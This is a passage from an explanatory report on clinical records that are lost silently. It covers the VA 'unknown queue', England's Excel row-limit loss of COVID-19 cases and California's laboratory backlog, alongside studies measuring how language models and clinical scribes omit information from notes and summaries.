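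People who use the data later may not have access to the evidence either. *Sociodemographic differences in linkage error* explains that researchers who use linked data generally don't receive names and addresses, for privacy reasons, so they cannot check the matches themselves and must rely on the linking organisation's reports about quality. *Reflections on modern methods* lists the forms these errors take in the data researchers receive, including misclassified patients, unrepresentative samples and visibly missing data. A researcher who checks only for empty fields would find just the missing data.

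Training a predictive model can make the error permanent. Suppose the hospital trains one to predict which patients will have critical results and uses the True-or-False column as the correct answer. The intensive-care patients with skipped results become examples of very sick people whose results were fine. Testing the model on patients held back from training would not expose the mistake if their labels come from the same column, because a prediction of "not critical" for a patient with skipped results would count as correct.

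Gurupur and colleagues cite evidence that gaps affect predictions. In one study, patterns of missing data differed by race and made clinical predictions less fair and less accurate. In another, patients who delayed care or struggled to afford it had less reliable records. Many of these gaps are information that nobody recorded, so the studies show how uneven data affect a model rather than how often pipelines make data uneven.

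### Whether language models notice what is missing

A hospital might use a language model to check the output for gaps. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a much easier version of this task in *AbsenceBench*. They gave each model an original text and a copy with about 10% of the lines removed, and asked it to list the missing lines. The 4,302 tasks used poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub. The original and the copy together averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments).

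The score, called F1, combines precision and recall and reaches 100% only if the model lists every missing line and no others. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, at 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 69.6%. GPT-4o scored 42.0%. On the code changes, no model scored above 40.0%. A simple program that compares the two texts line by line would solve every task.

When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead of removing existing ones, the three models they tried scored about 99% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, so a 2% loss may be harder to detect than a larger one, although the researchers suspect the cause is that a long run of missing lines is easier to reproduce than many scattered ones.

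Fu and colleagues think the difficulty lies in attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on relevant parts of its input. A removed line leaves nothing in the copy for attention to draw on. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without extended reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 40.2% to 62.1%. The results fit the hypothesis but don't prove it, because a marker also shows where to look, which would help a human reader too.

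These scores are old, and newer models may do better. The AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, gives results only for the original 14 models. An agent that can run code could also compare the two texts with a program instead of reading them. Neither would help much with the hospital's list, because its reader has no complete original to compare it with.

Later studies with other tasks find the same asymmetry. Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys, and models found wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. In a related task, GPT-5.1 without reasoning scored 0.259 lower in F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, when listing all the members of a set than when judging them one at a time. With reasoning, the gap shrank to 0.008, but only for sets defined by a short, explicit rule.

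In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested models that check clinical notes against the transcript of the consultation. They made pairs of notes that differed in a single fact and measured how often the model rated the flawed note lower, where guessing would score 0.5. Eight versions of the checker scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flawed note contained an added or altered fact, and 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. These versions ran without extended reasoning, which probably lowered their scores. The researchers' own production checker, tested separately, scored only 0.518 on missing facts.

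Rewording the question "is anything missing?" barely helped. The checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, which replaced a general search for gaps with checks for specific items. With reasoning switched on, the best such method flagged 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.2% of the complete ones. People may catch omissions and factual errors at more similar rates, though they are not necessarily more thorough. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of each.

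## Clinical records lost by automated systems

The hospital in the running example is invented, but health services have lost real records in similar ways. In 2020, ordinary software lost doctors' orders at a US veterans' hospital, positive COVID-19 tests in England and laboratory reports in California. No language model was involved. The original records survived each time, so staff could recover them once they knew about the problem, but by then patients and health officials had lost days or months.

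### Orders in the "unknown queue"

In October 2020, the Mann-Grandstaff VA Medical Center in Spokane, Washington, became the first VA hospital to use the department's new electronic health record, supplied by Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022. The VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) later investigated what happened to orders entered in the system. An order is a request to another service, such as to take an X-ray or schedule an appointment.

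According to VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a doctor entering an order had to choose a location from a drop-down list. Cerner had matched each type of order to the locations that could carry it out, but the list also showed locations with no match. If the doctor picked one of those, the software accepted the order and indicated success, but sent it to a store called the unknown queue. The clinic never received it, so nobody there called the patient.

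The queue quarantined the orders it could not deliver, but hospital staff didn't know it existed. Even after they found out, they could not open it themselves. A Cerner employee had to send them a daily list of the orders, which they then cancelled and re-entered one by one. One VA leader compared the arrangement to a post office that stuffs undeliverable mail behind a bush. VA's old record system alerted the doctor in this situation and would not let anyone sign an invalid order.

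| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2020 | The Spokane hospital starts using the new record |
| 28 October 2020 | A radiology technician reports lost orders after patients ask about scans that nobody has scheduled |
| 29 October 2020 | Cerner's service desk finds more than 2,000 lost orders |
| June 2021 | VA starts a clinical review of patients with orders in the queue |
| September 2021 | Cerner finishes removing unmatched locations from the list |
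| February 2022 | The software begins to warn doctors who choose an unmatched location |
| March 2022 | VA staff can list the queue's contents themselves |
| June 2022 | VA OIG finds 522 orders in the queue across six medical centres |

Staff found the first lost orders within four days, which is quick compared with the 60-day backup failure that Wu described. But the software kept losing orders, and by June 2021 it had failed to deliver 11,043, including 8,531 for radiology. The first 2,000 came from the changeover, when staff had to copy radiology orders from the old system by hand, so the problem may have looked like a one-off. Doctors also kept getting the same false confirmation for another 16 months.

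### Harm to patients and the dispute over the count

VA clinicians reviewed 1,286 of the orders and found 149 cases in which the delay had harmed a patient. They rated the harm as major in 2 cases, moderate in 52 and minor in 95.

In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist ordered a follow-up appointment in four weeks for a homeless man with depression. The order went to the unknown queue, and nobody scheduled the visit. Six weeks after the first appointment, the man called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself, and a hospital admitted him. In a moderate case, a patient with swollen legs never got an appointment to be measured for compression stockings. Almost six months after the order, he went to urgent care because the swelling had worsened.

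The minor category covers delays without an injury or extra care, but it can include long delays, and harm from missed care can appear after a review ends. A patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment about treatment. In April 2022, shortly before that appointment, a doctor diagnosed chronic kidney disease caused by the diabetes. VA OIG does not claim that the delay contributed to the disease. But the review data it received date from February 2022, so the clinicians who rated the harm presumably didn't know about the diagnosis.

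The 149 cases are about 12% of the orders reviewed, but that rate is not a reliable estimate for all 11,043 because VA OIG does not explain how the reviewers chose the 1,286. VA OIG also did not check VA's data independently.

VA's deputy secretary, Donald Remy, also disputed the larger number. He argued that clinicians had created the radiology orders by mistake for walk-in patients, so only the other 2,512 orders were unfilled. VA OIG answered that radiology staff had to follow up on every radiology order. The 11,043 orders fairly measure how often the software misrouted an order, but probably far fewer patients missed care because of it.

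They also disagreed about whether the problem was over. In June 2022, the official in charge of the programme told VA OIG that the repair work was complete and that the queue held an average of 28 orders. VA OIG had checked that morning and found 522. Much of the gap is explained by the figures' different scope, since Remy's written response gives 28 as the average for Spokane alone in May, while the 522 orders came from six medical centres. Still, anyone who heard only the lower figure would have underestimated how many orders were waiting.

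Remy described the queue as a deliberate failsafe that staff were supposed to check, and said hospital leaders in the Pacific Northwest wanted to keep it now that they knew how to use it. That is a reasonable defence of having a queue, because without one the software would have to reject such orders or lose them, but it doesn't excuse telling the doctor that the order had gone through.

During the recovery, the first round of clinical review took more than 400 hours, a second review by physicians took almost 56, and hospital staff needed an estimated 597 more to act on the orders.

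In February 2023, VA OIG closed its recommendation to evaluate the queue and its repairs, marking it as implemented. It had already closed its other recommendation, to review why Cerner had not told VA about the queue, as "not implemented". Nextgov's *Issues with VA’s new EHR have contributed to patient harms* (2024) reports that VA has since addressed the problem.

### English COVID-19 cases beyond the last row

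Public Health England, then the national public health agency, lost records of positive COVID-19 tests when it loaded laboratory results into Excel spreadsheets. An Excel sheet has a fixed number of rows, and the process left out any records that did not fit. Cases went from the spreadsheets into the published daily figures and to contact tracers, who called infected people, asked whom they had met and told those contacts to isolate.

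The BBC reported in October 2020 that the agency was using an old Excel format with room for about 65,000 rows. Each test took up several rows, so a sheet was full after roughly 1,400 cases. Fetzer and Graeber, in *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, put the loss at 15,841 cases between 25 September and 2 October, or 15 to 20% of all cases in England at the time. Public Health England published the number missing from each day's figures:

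| Date in 2020 | Cases left out |
|---|---|
| 25 September | 957 |
| 26 September | 744 |
| 27 September | 757 |
| 28 September | 0 |
| 29 September | 1,415 |
| 30 September | 3,049 |
| 1 October | 4,133 |
| 2 October | 4,786 |

Three-quarters of the missing cases fall in the last three days. A row limit removes everything above a fixed number, so the loss grows with the epidemic and a rising curve looks flat. From 29 September to 2 October, the published total stayed close to 7,000 cases a day. With the missing cases added, the figure for 2 October would have been nearly 12,000.

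The people who had been tested received their results and advice to isolate as usual, so they had no reason to complain. Their contacts missed out, and most could not have known that a tracer should have called them.

The agency found the fault during the night of 2 October. In its announcement, it described a technical issue in loading the data but did not explain what had prompted the discovery. Staff passed the missing cases to the contact tracers at once and split the files into smaller batches that would fit. Tracing for the earliest cases started about a week late, by which time many of the contacts could already have infected others.

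### How many infections the delay caused

The error delayed tracing more in some areas than in others, which gave the economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber a rare chance to measure the effect of tracing. They compared areas where many cases had gone missing with areas where few had. If the areas were otherwise alike, any later difference in infections should come from the delay.

Fetzer and Graeber's working paper links the error to more than 125,000 additional infections and more than 1,500 additional deaths, which they call conservative estimates. The published version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021), reports that properly traced cases led to 63% fewer new infections and 66% fewer deaths over the following six weeks than cases the system had initially missed.

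These effects are large for a delay of a week or less, at about eight additional infections for every delayed case and one additional death for every ten or eleven delayed cases. A single untraced person would rarely infect eight others directly, but each infected contact can infect more people, and six weeks leaves time for several rounds of transmission. The backlog also reached the tracers all at once, so some of the harm may have come from delays to other people's cases.

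The estimate depends mainly on the assumption that chance determined which areas lost the most cases. The study's *Non-Technical Summary* describes the areas as "otherwise comparable". This is open to some doubt, because the row limit left out the most cases when numbers were rising fastest. If students returning to university had just set off an outbreak in one city, that city might have had both more missing cases and more infections afterwards, even if contact tracing had no effect. Adjusting for each area's earlier infections helps, but it can't rule out an outbreak that began in the same week as the error.

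The estimate also assumes that people from badly affected areas did not infect people elsewhere. If they did, the comparison areas would also have had additional cases, which would shrink the difference between the two groups and could make the estimate too low. Nobody ran a controlled trial, and withholding tracing to run one would have been unethical. The study is good evidence that the delay caused many infections, but I would put less weight on the exact totals.

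### California's delayed laboratory reports

California lost records a few weeks before England did. Laboratories there send results for reportable diseases to a state database called CalREDIE, which county health departments use to find and trace cases. Mark Ghaly, the state's health secretary, said at a briefing on 7 August 2020 that two separate faults had interrupted the flow of results.

The first began with a server outage on 25 July. Staff made a temporary change to cope with it but didn't switch it off as planned, and reports piled up unprocessed. The second involved a digital certificate, which lets two computers confirm each other's identity before they exchange data. The state let the certificate expire, and for five days from 31 July it received no results from Quest Diagnostics, one of the largest commercial laboratories.

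The backlog held between 250,000 and 300,000 reports, but fewer missing COVID-19 cases, because the reports included negative results, other diseases and duplicates. State and county staff saw case numbers that were too low. On 3 August, Governor Gavin Newsom called a fall in the weekly average encouraging, and the next day Ghaly acknowledged that the data were incomplete. County health officers complained that they could no longer tell how the epidemic was developing in their counties.

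The state added server capacity and worked through the backlog in the days after the briefing. Counties started contact tracing late, as in England, but there is no comparable estimate of how many infections followed.

When a certificate expires, the connection is usually refused and the sending computer records an error. Such errors presumably existed somewhere in California too, but the people who read the case numbers had only those numbers, and a drop in reports looks the same as a drop in infections.

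### Why clinical staff rarely notice a missing record

The doctor who wrote a VA order, the scheduler at the clinic or the patient could have noticed that it had gone missing. But the scheduler had never seen the order, and the doctor had seen a confirmation on the screen and moved on to other patients. The 1,286 reviewed orders came from 273 doctors and other providers, fewer than five each on average, so any one provider had little chance of spotting a pattern.

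That left patients to notice the problem, and the queue came to light when some of them asked about their scans. But a patient has to remember that an appointment was due, know how long a wait is normal and be well enough to call. The homeless man with depression also had possible cognitive impairment, according to VA OIG, so he would have struggled to follow up on a missing appointment. A service that relies on patients to report lost records will tend to miss those of its most vulnerable patients.

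A family that calls about a patient's prescription may still get a false answer. In *VA staff flag dangerous errors ahead of new health records expansion*, Donovan Smith and Butler describe the case of Raymond Sands, a veteran with metastatic lung cancer who needed antibiotics in 2022. When his wife called VA, a pharmacy employee told her that the antibiotics were in the mail and gave her a tracking number. The new record system had shown the employee another veteran's parcel, and Sands's antibiotics were waiting at a nearby pharmacy. He received antibiotics after a 36-hour delay and died eight days later. VA rated the delay "catastrophic", although his illness makes it hard to know whether the delay shortened his life.

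In much of medicine, hearing nothing also usually means that nothing is wrong. Ward staff who send off a blood sample expect a phone call if the potassium level is dangerous and no call if it is normal. If the hospital's agent skips a result, they get no call, just as they would for a healthy patient. A missed appointment isn't a clear sign of a skipped record either, since the clinic may be running late or the patient may have decided not to come.

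*Why digital health fails silently* (Jabin, 2026) adds organisational reasons. Clinicians come to rely on software for checks they used to make themselves, such as whether a request arrived, but they can't see inside it. When information passes through several connected systems, it is often unclear who should verify it. The consequences also tend to appear later and elsewhere, where the staff don't know how the problem began.

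Responsibility was unclear at VA. Cerner controlled the matching of orders to locations, doctors chose the locations, and clinics scheduled the visits. Afterwards, Remy blamed data-entry errors and a shared failure by VA and Cerner to monitor the queue. VA OIG blamed Cerner for not telling VA staff about the queue. Cerner produced documents indicating that a VA leader had approved the queue in January 2020, but that leader and the leader's supervisor both told investigators they had not known about it. Cerner's customers had been discussing problems with the queue on an online help forum since at least 2014.

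Jabin also points out that good staff can hide a fault by working around it. Donovan Smith and Butler interviewed a nurse in Spokane who keeps her own spreadsheet of upcoming appointments because reminders have vanished from the system. Fewer of her patients miss appointments as a result, but managers then have less evidence that reminders are disappearing, and the patients of a colleague without a spreadsheet are no safer.

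Jabin's paper proposes a theory without testing it on new data. It draws largely on incident reports, so, like Wu's sample, it leaves out failures that nobody has noticed. Jabin accepts that some faults are immediately obvious and that others become easier to predict with experience. The theory fits the VA case well, but this is to be expected because it was built from similar incidents.

### What doctors do when they know something is missing

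Clinical information went missing long before hospitals relied on software to deliver it. For *Missing Clinical Information in NHS hospital outpatient clinics* (2011), Burnett, Deelchand and colleagues asked surgeons at three large British teaching hospitals to fill in a form whenever they lacked information they needed for an appointment. The hospitals still used paper records, with some results on computers.

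Over the summer of 2009, the surgeons saw 1,161 patients and reported missing information for 175 of them, or 15%. The rate was 4% at one hospital and 27% at another. Scans and test results were missing most often. Information was missing because merged hospitals had given patients several different numbers, doctors forgot their passwords, and temporary staff didn't know whether to look on paper or on a screen.

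The surgeons usually managed to proceed, relying on the patient for the missing information in 58% of these cases. They made a clinical decision without it for 37 patients, and 20 patients had to come back for another appointment. In 35 cases, the surgeon saw some risk of harm, mostly minor.

These figures depend on the judgement of busy doctors, who may have skipped forms or exaggerated problems that annoyed them. They also cover only the gaps a surgeon noticed. A surgeon who did not know that a colleague had ordered a blood test would not have reported its result as missing. The study therefore shows how doctors cope with a known gap, by asking the patient, postponing or accepting the risk, none of which they can do when they don't know about the gap.

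Hospitals may also underestimate how often records are missing unless they audit their clinics. Burnett and colleagues cite a 2008 survey in which hospitals that had done such audits reported that 3.3% of appointments went ahead without the full record, while hospitals that only estimated the figure put it at 0.3%.

### Incidents since the unknown queue

The VA system has had related failures since then. In 2022, a patient in Columbus, Ohio, missed a mental health appointment, and the software should have added him to a queue that prompts staff to reschedule. VA OIG found that an error kept the missed appointment out of this queue, which staff did read, unlike the unknown queue. The patient died of an accidental overdose about seven weeks after the missed appointment. VA OIG's *Scheduling Error of the New Electronic Health Record* (2024) concludes that inadequate mental health care also contributed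 to the death.

In August 2025, VA warned its staff that the system was failing to record information about upcoming appointments and that the problem had gone unresolved for two days, according to Donovan Smith and Butler. A VA spokesman told them that none of the incidents they asked about had affected patient care. Because of the warning, staff knew which information to distrust, so this failure was not silent.

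VA resumed the rollout at four Michigan sites on 11 April 2026, after a pause of nearly three years, according to MDedge's *VA Restarts EHR Rollout After Addressing Issues*. VA officials said they had fixed hundreds of problems. But in a letter to the VA secretary that August, Baumgartner (2026), a member of Congress, listed several of the Inspector General's recommendations about the system that were still open, including two from an audit of major performance incidents.

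The extent of the harm the system has done remains in dispute. By August 2025, VA's patient safety centre had counted 4,601 cases of harm in which the new record played a role, 10 of them catastrophic and 46 major. These include wrong doses and other errors as well as lost records. The VA spokesman said that more than 99% of the cases had caused no actual harm and that staff had followed instructions to flag every potential issue. That would leave at most 46 cases of actual harm, fewer than the 56 that VA's reviewers had rated catastrophic or major.

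A rise in safety reports is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect more safety problems or more thorough reporting. A nurses' organisation quoted in FedScoop's *VA secretary* said that reports triple after a hospital adopts the system and are still elevated two years later. VA Secretary Doug Collins attributed the increase to closer surveillance and a strong culture of reporting, and said VA had found no matching increase in harm.

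## Omissions when language models process clinical records

The software that lost records at VA, in England and in California moved data without interpreting them. Hospitals now also use language models to read clinical text. A model can lose a document in the same ways, and it can also receive a whole letter but leave out an important sentence.

Suppose a hospital gives a language model 1,000 clinic letters and three jobs. The first is to extract every drug allergy into a list that the pharmacy loads into a table. The second is to summarise each patient's record for the next doctor. The third is to find everyone with diabetes who is due an eye examination, so that the hospital can invite them. Researchers select patients for studies in much the same way.

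### Where each job can lose information

For extraction, a program usually asks the model to answer in a fixed format that other software can read. One row of the allergy list might look like this:

```json
{"letter": 412, "drug": "penicillin", "reaction": "anaphylaxis"}
```

If the parser accepts only "mild", "moderate" or "severe" as a reaction, it rejects this row. Code that skips rejected rows then omits one of the most dangerous allergies in the letters. The pharmacist sees no entry for that patient, just as for a patient without allergies. An engineer who counted rejected rows would notice the omission. Otherwise, the pharmacist will learn of the allergy only if the patient mentions it before taking penicillin.

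A summary of a patient's record can omit information because the note containing it never reached the model. For example, a program that sends the newest notes first may reach the model's length limit before it gets to a note about a reaction to an anaesthetic ten years ago. The model can also receive that note and leave the reaction out of the summary. A doctor who knows the patient well might notice either omission, but doctors need summaries most for patients they don't know.

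In the third job, a patient's diabetes diagnosis may appear only in a scanned letter from another hospital. If the program can't read the scan, the model finds no sign of diabetes. A badly written query can also omit patients. Dutta and Moharir give the example of an agent that selects patients by visit date instead of diagnosis date. The staff see a list of people who all have diabetes, while a missing patient gets no invitation and may not know that one was due.

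### Recall and precision in extraction

As with the critical-results list, precision is the share of extracted entries that are correct, and recall is the share of the allergies in the letters that the model extracted. Suppose the 1,000 letters mention 300 allergies and the hospital tries two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies in the letters | 300 | 300 |
| Entries extracted | 250 | 150 |
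| Correct entries | 245 | 147 |
| Precision | 98% | 98% |
| Recall | 82% | 49% |

A pharmacist who checks every entry against its letter will find that 98% of each model's entries are correct, but this check won't show that Model B missed more than half of the allergies. Finding the omissions requires reading the letters and counting all 300 allergies in them.

Accuracy per letter can be even more misleading. If no letter mentions more than one allergy, 700 letters mention none, so a program that extracted nothing would be correct for 70% of all the letters.

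An evaluation can also hide failures by leaving out documents the model could not read. Suppose 100 of the letters were scans that Model A could not read, and they contained 40 of the 300 allergies. If an evaluator excludes those letters, recall on the rest is 245 out of 260, or 94%. The pharmacy needs to know the recall across all the letters, which is 245 out of 300, or 82%.

These recall figures come from comparing the list with the letters, so an allergy that no doctor wrote down does not count as a miss. Such gaps are common in clinical records. Gurupur and colleagues cite a Belgian study in which hospitals often failed to record even height and weight.

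### Notes drafted from consultations

The largest hand-checked study, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), measured omissions and invented content separately in 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

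| | Omissions | Invented content |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts | 191 of 12,999 in the notes |
| Rate | 3.45% | 1.47% |
| Average per note | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Major errors | 286 (16.7%) | 84 (44%) |

The two rates have different denominators, so comparing them directly understates the gap. Per note, the doctors marked about nine times as many omitted sentences as invented ones. Part of that difference may arise because a patient can take several sentences to convey one fact.

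The denominator of the 3.45% also includes greetings and small talk that belong in no note, so the figure is not the share of clinical facts that the model missed. If only a fifth of the transcript sentences had been clinically relevant, the model would have missed 17% of those. Asgari and colleagues do not report how many sentences were relevant, so readers cannot calculate recall from their figures.

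The paper concludes that invented content is more likely to cause harm, and an invention was more likely than an omission to be major. But the notes had more than three times as many major omissions as major inventions, so a hospital that checked only for inventions would miss most of the serious errors.

Changing the prompt greatly reduced major omissions. After one revision, which told the model, among other things, to include important negative findings and always to state whether the patient had drug allergies, they fell from 24 to 10 over 25 notes. In another series, they fell from 61 to none. However, the researchers compared prompts on the same consultations they were using to improve them. Also, even if the true rate were one note in nine with a major omission, a set of 25 notes would have none about 5% of the time.

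The model made 47 major omissions when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then wrote the note from that list, compared with 24 when it used a structured prompt without that step. A fact missing from the list presumably cannot appear in the note. Several prompts also told the model to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" in empty fields. This is clearer than a blank, but the model would write the same words whether it overlooked an allergy or the transcript mentioned none.

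All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the baseline prompts came from the company's product. GPT-4 is an old model, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how current products perform.

### Three commercial scribes

An ambient scribe is a product that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. The consultations were recordings with actor patients, existing US encounters and scenarios the researchers wrote, so no real patient was involved.

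A language model searched each note for errors in twelve passes. Two models then tried to refute each candidate error that had passed an importance filter, and a third settled their disagreements. Of 5,898 candidates, 618 survived, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one surviving error. Clinicians checked two small samples of these errors and upheld 20 of 21 in one and all 12 in the other.

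Omissions made up 143 of the 618 findings and appeared in 15.4% of the notes. One product repeatedly left out the doctor's working diagnosis. In one consultation, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included only the resulting advice and not the diagnosis. In another, the patient answered a question about allergies, but the note recorded a prescription without the patient's allergy status. A doctor who signs such a note straight after the consultation could still remember what was said, but a colleague reading it a month later would not have that memory to rely on.

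Of the 617 graded findings, 476 were rated critical, so the severity grades look far worse than those of Asgari and colleagues. But these findings cover all types of error, and the filter and the panel had already removed many minor ones.

The instruction to the reviewing models affected the results more than anything else the researchers varied. Given the same 1,295 candidate errors, one model confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Omission rates from different studies therefore can't be compared unless the studies used similar standards. Fox and colleagues cite a pilot in which physicians reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported omissions in 18% of them, which is close to 15.4%. But both methods probably missed some omissions, so the agreement offers limited reassurance. The same group's test of automated checkers showed that language models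 are poor at noticing missing facts, and physicians can report only the omissions they notice.

### Summaries of existing records

A summary of a hospital chart is harder to check than a summary of one conversation, because the chart can run to hundreds of pages. In four studies, clinicians judged such summaries or shorter ones.

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) collected comments from ten physicians on a tool built into the record system at UC San Diego. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries with the emergency doctor's original note. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports on a ten-week trial of MedAgentBrief, an agent that drafted nightly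 summaries for physicians at Stanford. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* is the most relevant of the four to unread attachments, because its agent summarised outside records in different file formats.

| Source | Summaries judged | Omissions | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahl and colleagues | 147 | 46 comments about missing information | 5 comments about invented or erroneous information |
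| Williams and colleagues | 100 by GPT-4 | In 47% | Invented content in 42% |
| TechTarget | 100 | In 25% | Inaccuracies in 20%, invented content in 2% |
| Breast oncology study | 62 | Low rating for thoroughness in 45% | Errors of any kind in 40% |

The tool at UC San Diego lost information in two ways. It could handle only 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, including its own answer. One physician complained that this limit had restricted a summary to two notes. Another summary did not mention that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes it covered. Newer models accept far more text, which should help with the first problem but not necessarily the second.

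Kahl and colleagues also found that some physicians gave a summary a positive rating on the vendor's form and then criticised it in writing. A hospital that monitored only the ratings would have missed those complaints.

MedAgentBrief's design may partly explain its low rate of invented facts. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes an agent that drafts a summary from the admission note and the final progress note, then works through the remaining notes in date order and tags each new statement with its source. Finally, it checks the summary for claims that the notes don't support. The paper describes no equivalent check for facts in the notes that the summary omits. A missing tag wouldn't reveal a skipped note either, because a note that was read but added nothing new would also have no tag.

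### Searching for omissions in the full record

In these studies, clinicians reported what they happened to notice or compared a summary with a short reference. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) searched the source notes systematically in *OmitEHR*. They trained a model on 3,500 hospital admissions to predict which sentences doctors include in their own summaries. For a new admission, a language model checks whether the AI-written summary covers each of the 100 highest-ranked sentences from the notes. The method flags any sentences that are not covered as possible omissions.

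Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidate omissions for each of 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the 250 candidates as clinically meaningful omissions, an average of 5.6 per summary. Both confirmed 71, an average of 2.8, and 24 of the 25 summaries had at least one omission that both confirmed.

These averages are far higher than the other studies suggest, even though the clinicians looked at only ten candidates per summary. The method probably explains much of the difference, because it gave the clinicians something specific to judge. It may also have made them too generous, since each candidate came with a short AI-written explanation of its context and the researchers included no unimportant sentences as a control.

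Even this study measures the method's precision but not its recall. To find every omission, clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission, which was impractical. The top 100 sentences contained only about half of the important ones, according to the labels used in training, so the method never checks many sentences that might matter. It also learns what is important from doctors' past summaries, so if doctors habitually left out a certain kind of fact, it would learn to treat that kind of fact as unimportant.

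Clinicians often disagree about what belongs in a summary. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines an omission as an important source sentence that the summary does not cover. Agreement between two clinicians was 0.85 for hospital summaries and 0.72 for consultation notes, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement.

Summaries written by doctors are also imperfect references. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections and found material discrepancies with the transcript in every one, averaging 10.7 per note in the first collection and 7.1 in the second. Missing facts were the most common type in the first collection. An evaluation that uses such notes as its reference will not count a model's omission if the doctor left out the same fact.

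Direct comparisons between doctors and models conflict. In Asgari and colleagues' study, clinicians who wrote notes from the same kind of transcript omitted less than GPT-4. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used simulated primary-care records, and the AI summary got the higher overall rating in 25 of 70 cases. Reviewers praised those AI summaries for not omitting important information, and one of the corresponding clinician-written summaries had a significant omission. Both results may be right, because writing up one conversation is much easier for a doctor than condensing years of records.

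### Extraction, patient selection and agents

There is less evidence about the hospital's other two jobs. None of these studies counts the rows that a parser discarded or the patients whom a model left off a recall list. Their omission rates don't transfer easily to those jobs, because a summary is supposed to leave things out, unlike a list of allergies.

*Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* shows examples of omissions in discharge instructions but does not estimate how common they are, because such errors are difficult to label reliably. Giving no estimate is better than giving an unreliable one, but it leaves hospitals without a figure to plan with.

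Dividing a task among several agents may reduce omissions. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested this for stroke patients and reports a mean omission rate of 24.5%, compared with 38.5% for a single model. The rate of invented content also fell, from 33.6% to 20.6%. The omission rates are for treatment advice, so they don't show how often an agent would skip a whole document.

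### Documents and summaries left out of the count

Few of the evaluations fully report what happened to each document. In Asgari and colleagues' study, the doctors at least assessed 450 notes, the number expected from 18 experiments with 25 consultations each.

The Stanford trial produced 1,274 summaries, but physicians gave safety feedback on only 100. If they were more likely to comment on summaries they had read closely, the 25% omission rate might not hold for the other 1,174. At UC San Diego, 61 of the 208 summaries had no written comments. Kahl and colleagues also counted 27 comments about the length limit separately from the 46 about missing information. To a doctor, a note that never reached the model is also missing information, so the count of 46 probably understates the problem.

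Lin and colleagues searched only the written notes from each admission, so a test result found only in the laboratory system, or a letter kept only as a scan, could not count as an omission.

Fox and colleagues name seven notes that they left out, and they explain that two products have no note for one consultation because nobody captured it. They also disclose that if a reviewing model's reply failed or could not be read, the panel treated it as a vote against the candidate error. This rule is defensible in a study meant to count only well-supported errors, but a technical fault in a reviewing model then makes the scribes look better.

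### The state of evidence on harm to patients

None of these studies reports a confirmed case in which a patient was harmed because an AI agent skipped a record, but they were poorly placed to find one. Asgari and colleagues and Fox and colleagues used no real patients, and Kahl and colleagues worked in a test environment. The Stanford physicians rated the harm that an unedited summary might cause rather than following patients to see what happened.

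Those ratings were fairly reassuring. The physicians saw no potential for harm in 88% of the summaries they rated. They judged one summary likely to cause moderate harm, but two investigators then concluded that it posed no risk. Williams and colleagues also found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. The breast oncology study is more worrying, since clinicians classed 13 of the 25 reported errors as serious enough to affect treatment, but these included errors other than omissions.

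According to TechTarget, the Stanford researchers wrote that physicians could identify the omissions during review. Their data included only omissions that physicians had reported, so this had to be true of all of them.

Other studies of medical summarisation have rarely assessed harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, cites a review of 30 papers in which only one analysed risks to patient safety. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review that also covers clinical agents, argues that evaluators should test whether an agent "fails detectably and recoverably" when information is missing.

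Ordinary incident reports would probably not reveal that an AI agent skipped a record. Suppose a scanned letter mentions a suspicious shadow on a patient's lung, but the hospital's agent cannot read the scan and leaves the letter out of its summary. Eight months later, another doctor diagnoses cancer and reports a delay. The doctor will probably write that nobody acted on the letter, which looks like a human oversight.

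The report would have to state that the doctor had relied on an AI summary, and identify the software version, to connect the delay to the agent. The hospital would also need to have kept the summary as the doctor first saw it and a log of the documents the agent received, opened, cut short or failed to read. At VA, investigators could trace the lost orders because the unknown queue had kept them. If an agent skips a letter without logging the skip, an investigator has only the letter and a summary that doesn't mention it.

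## Accounting for every record

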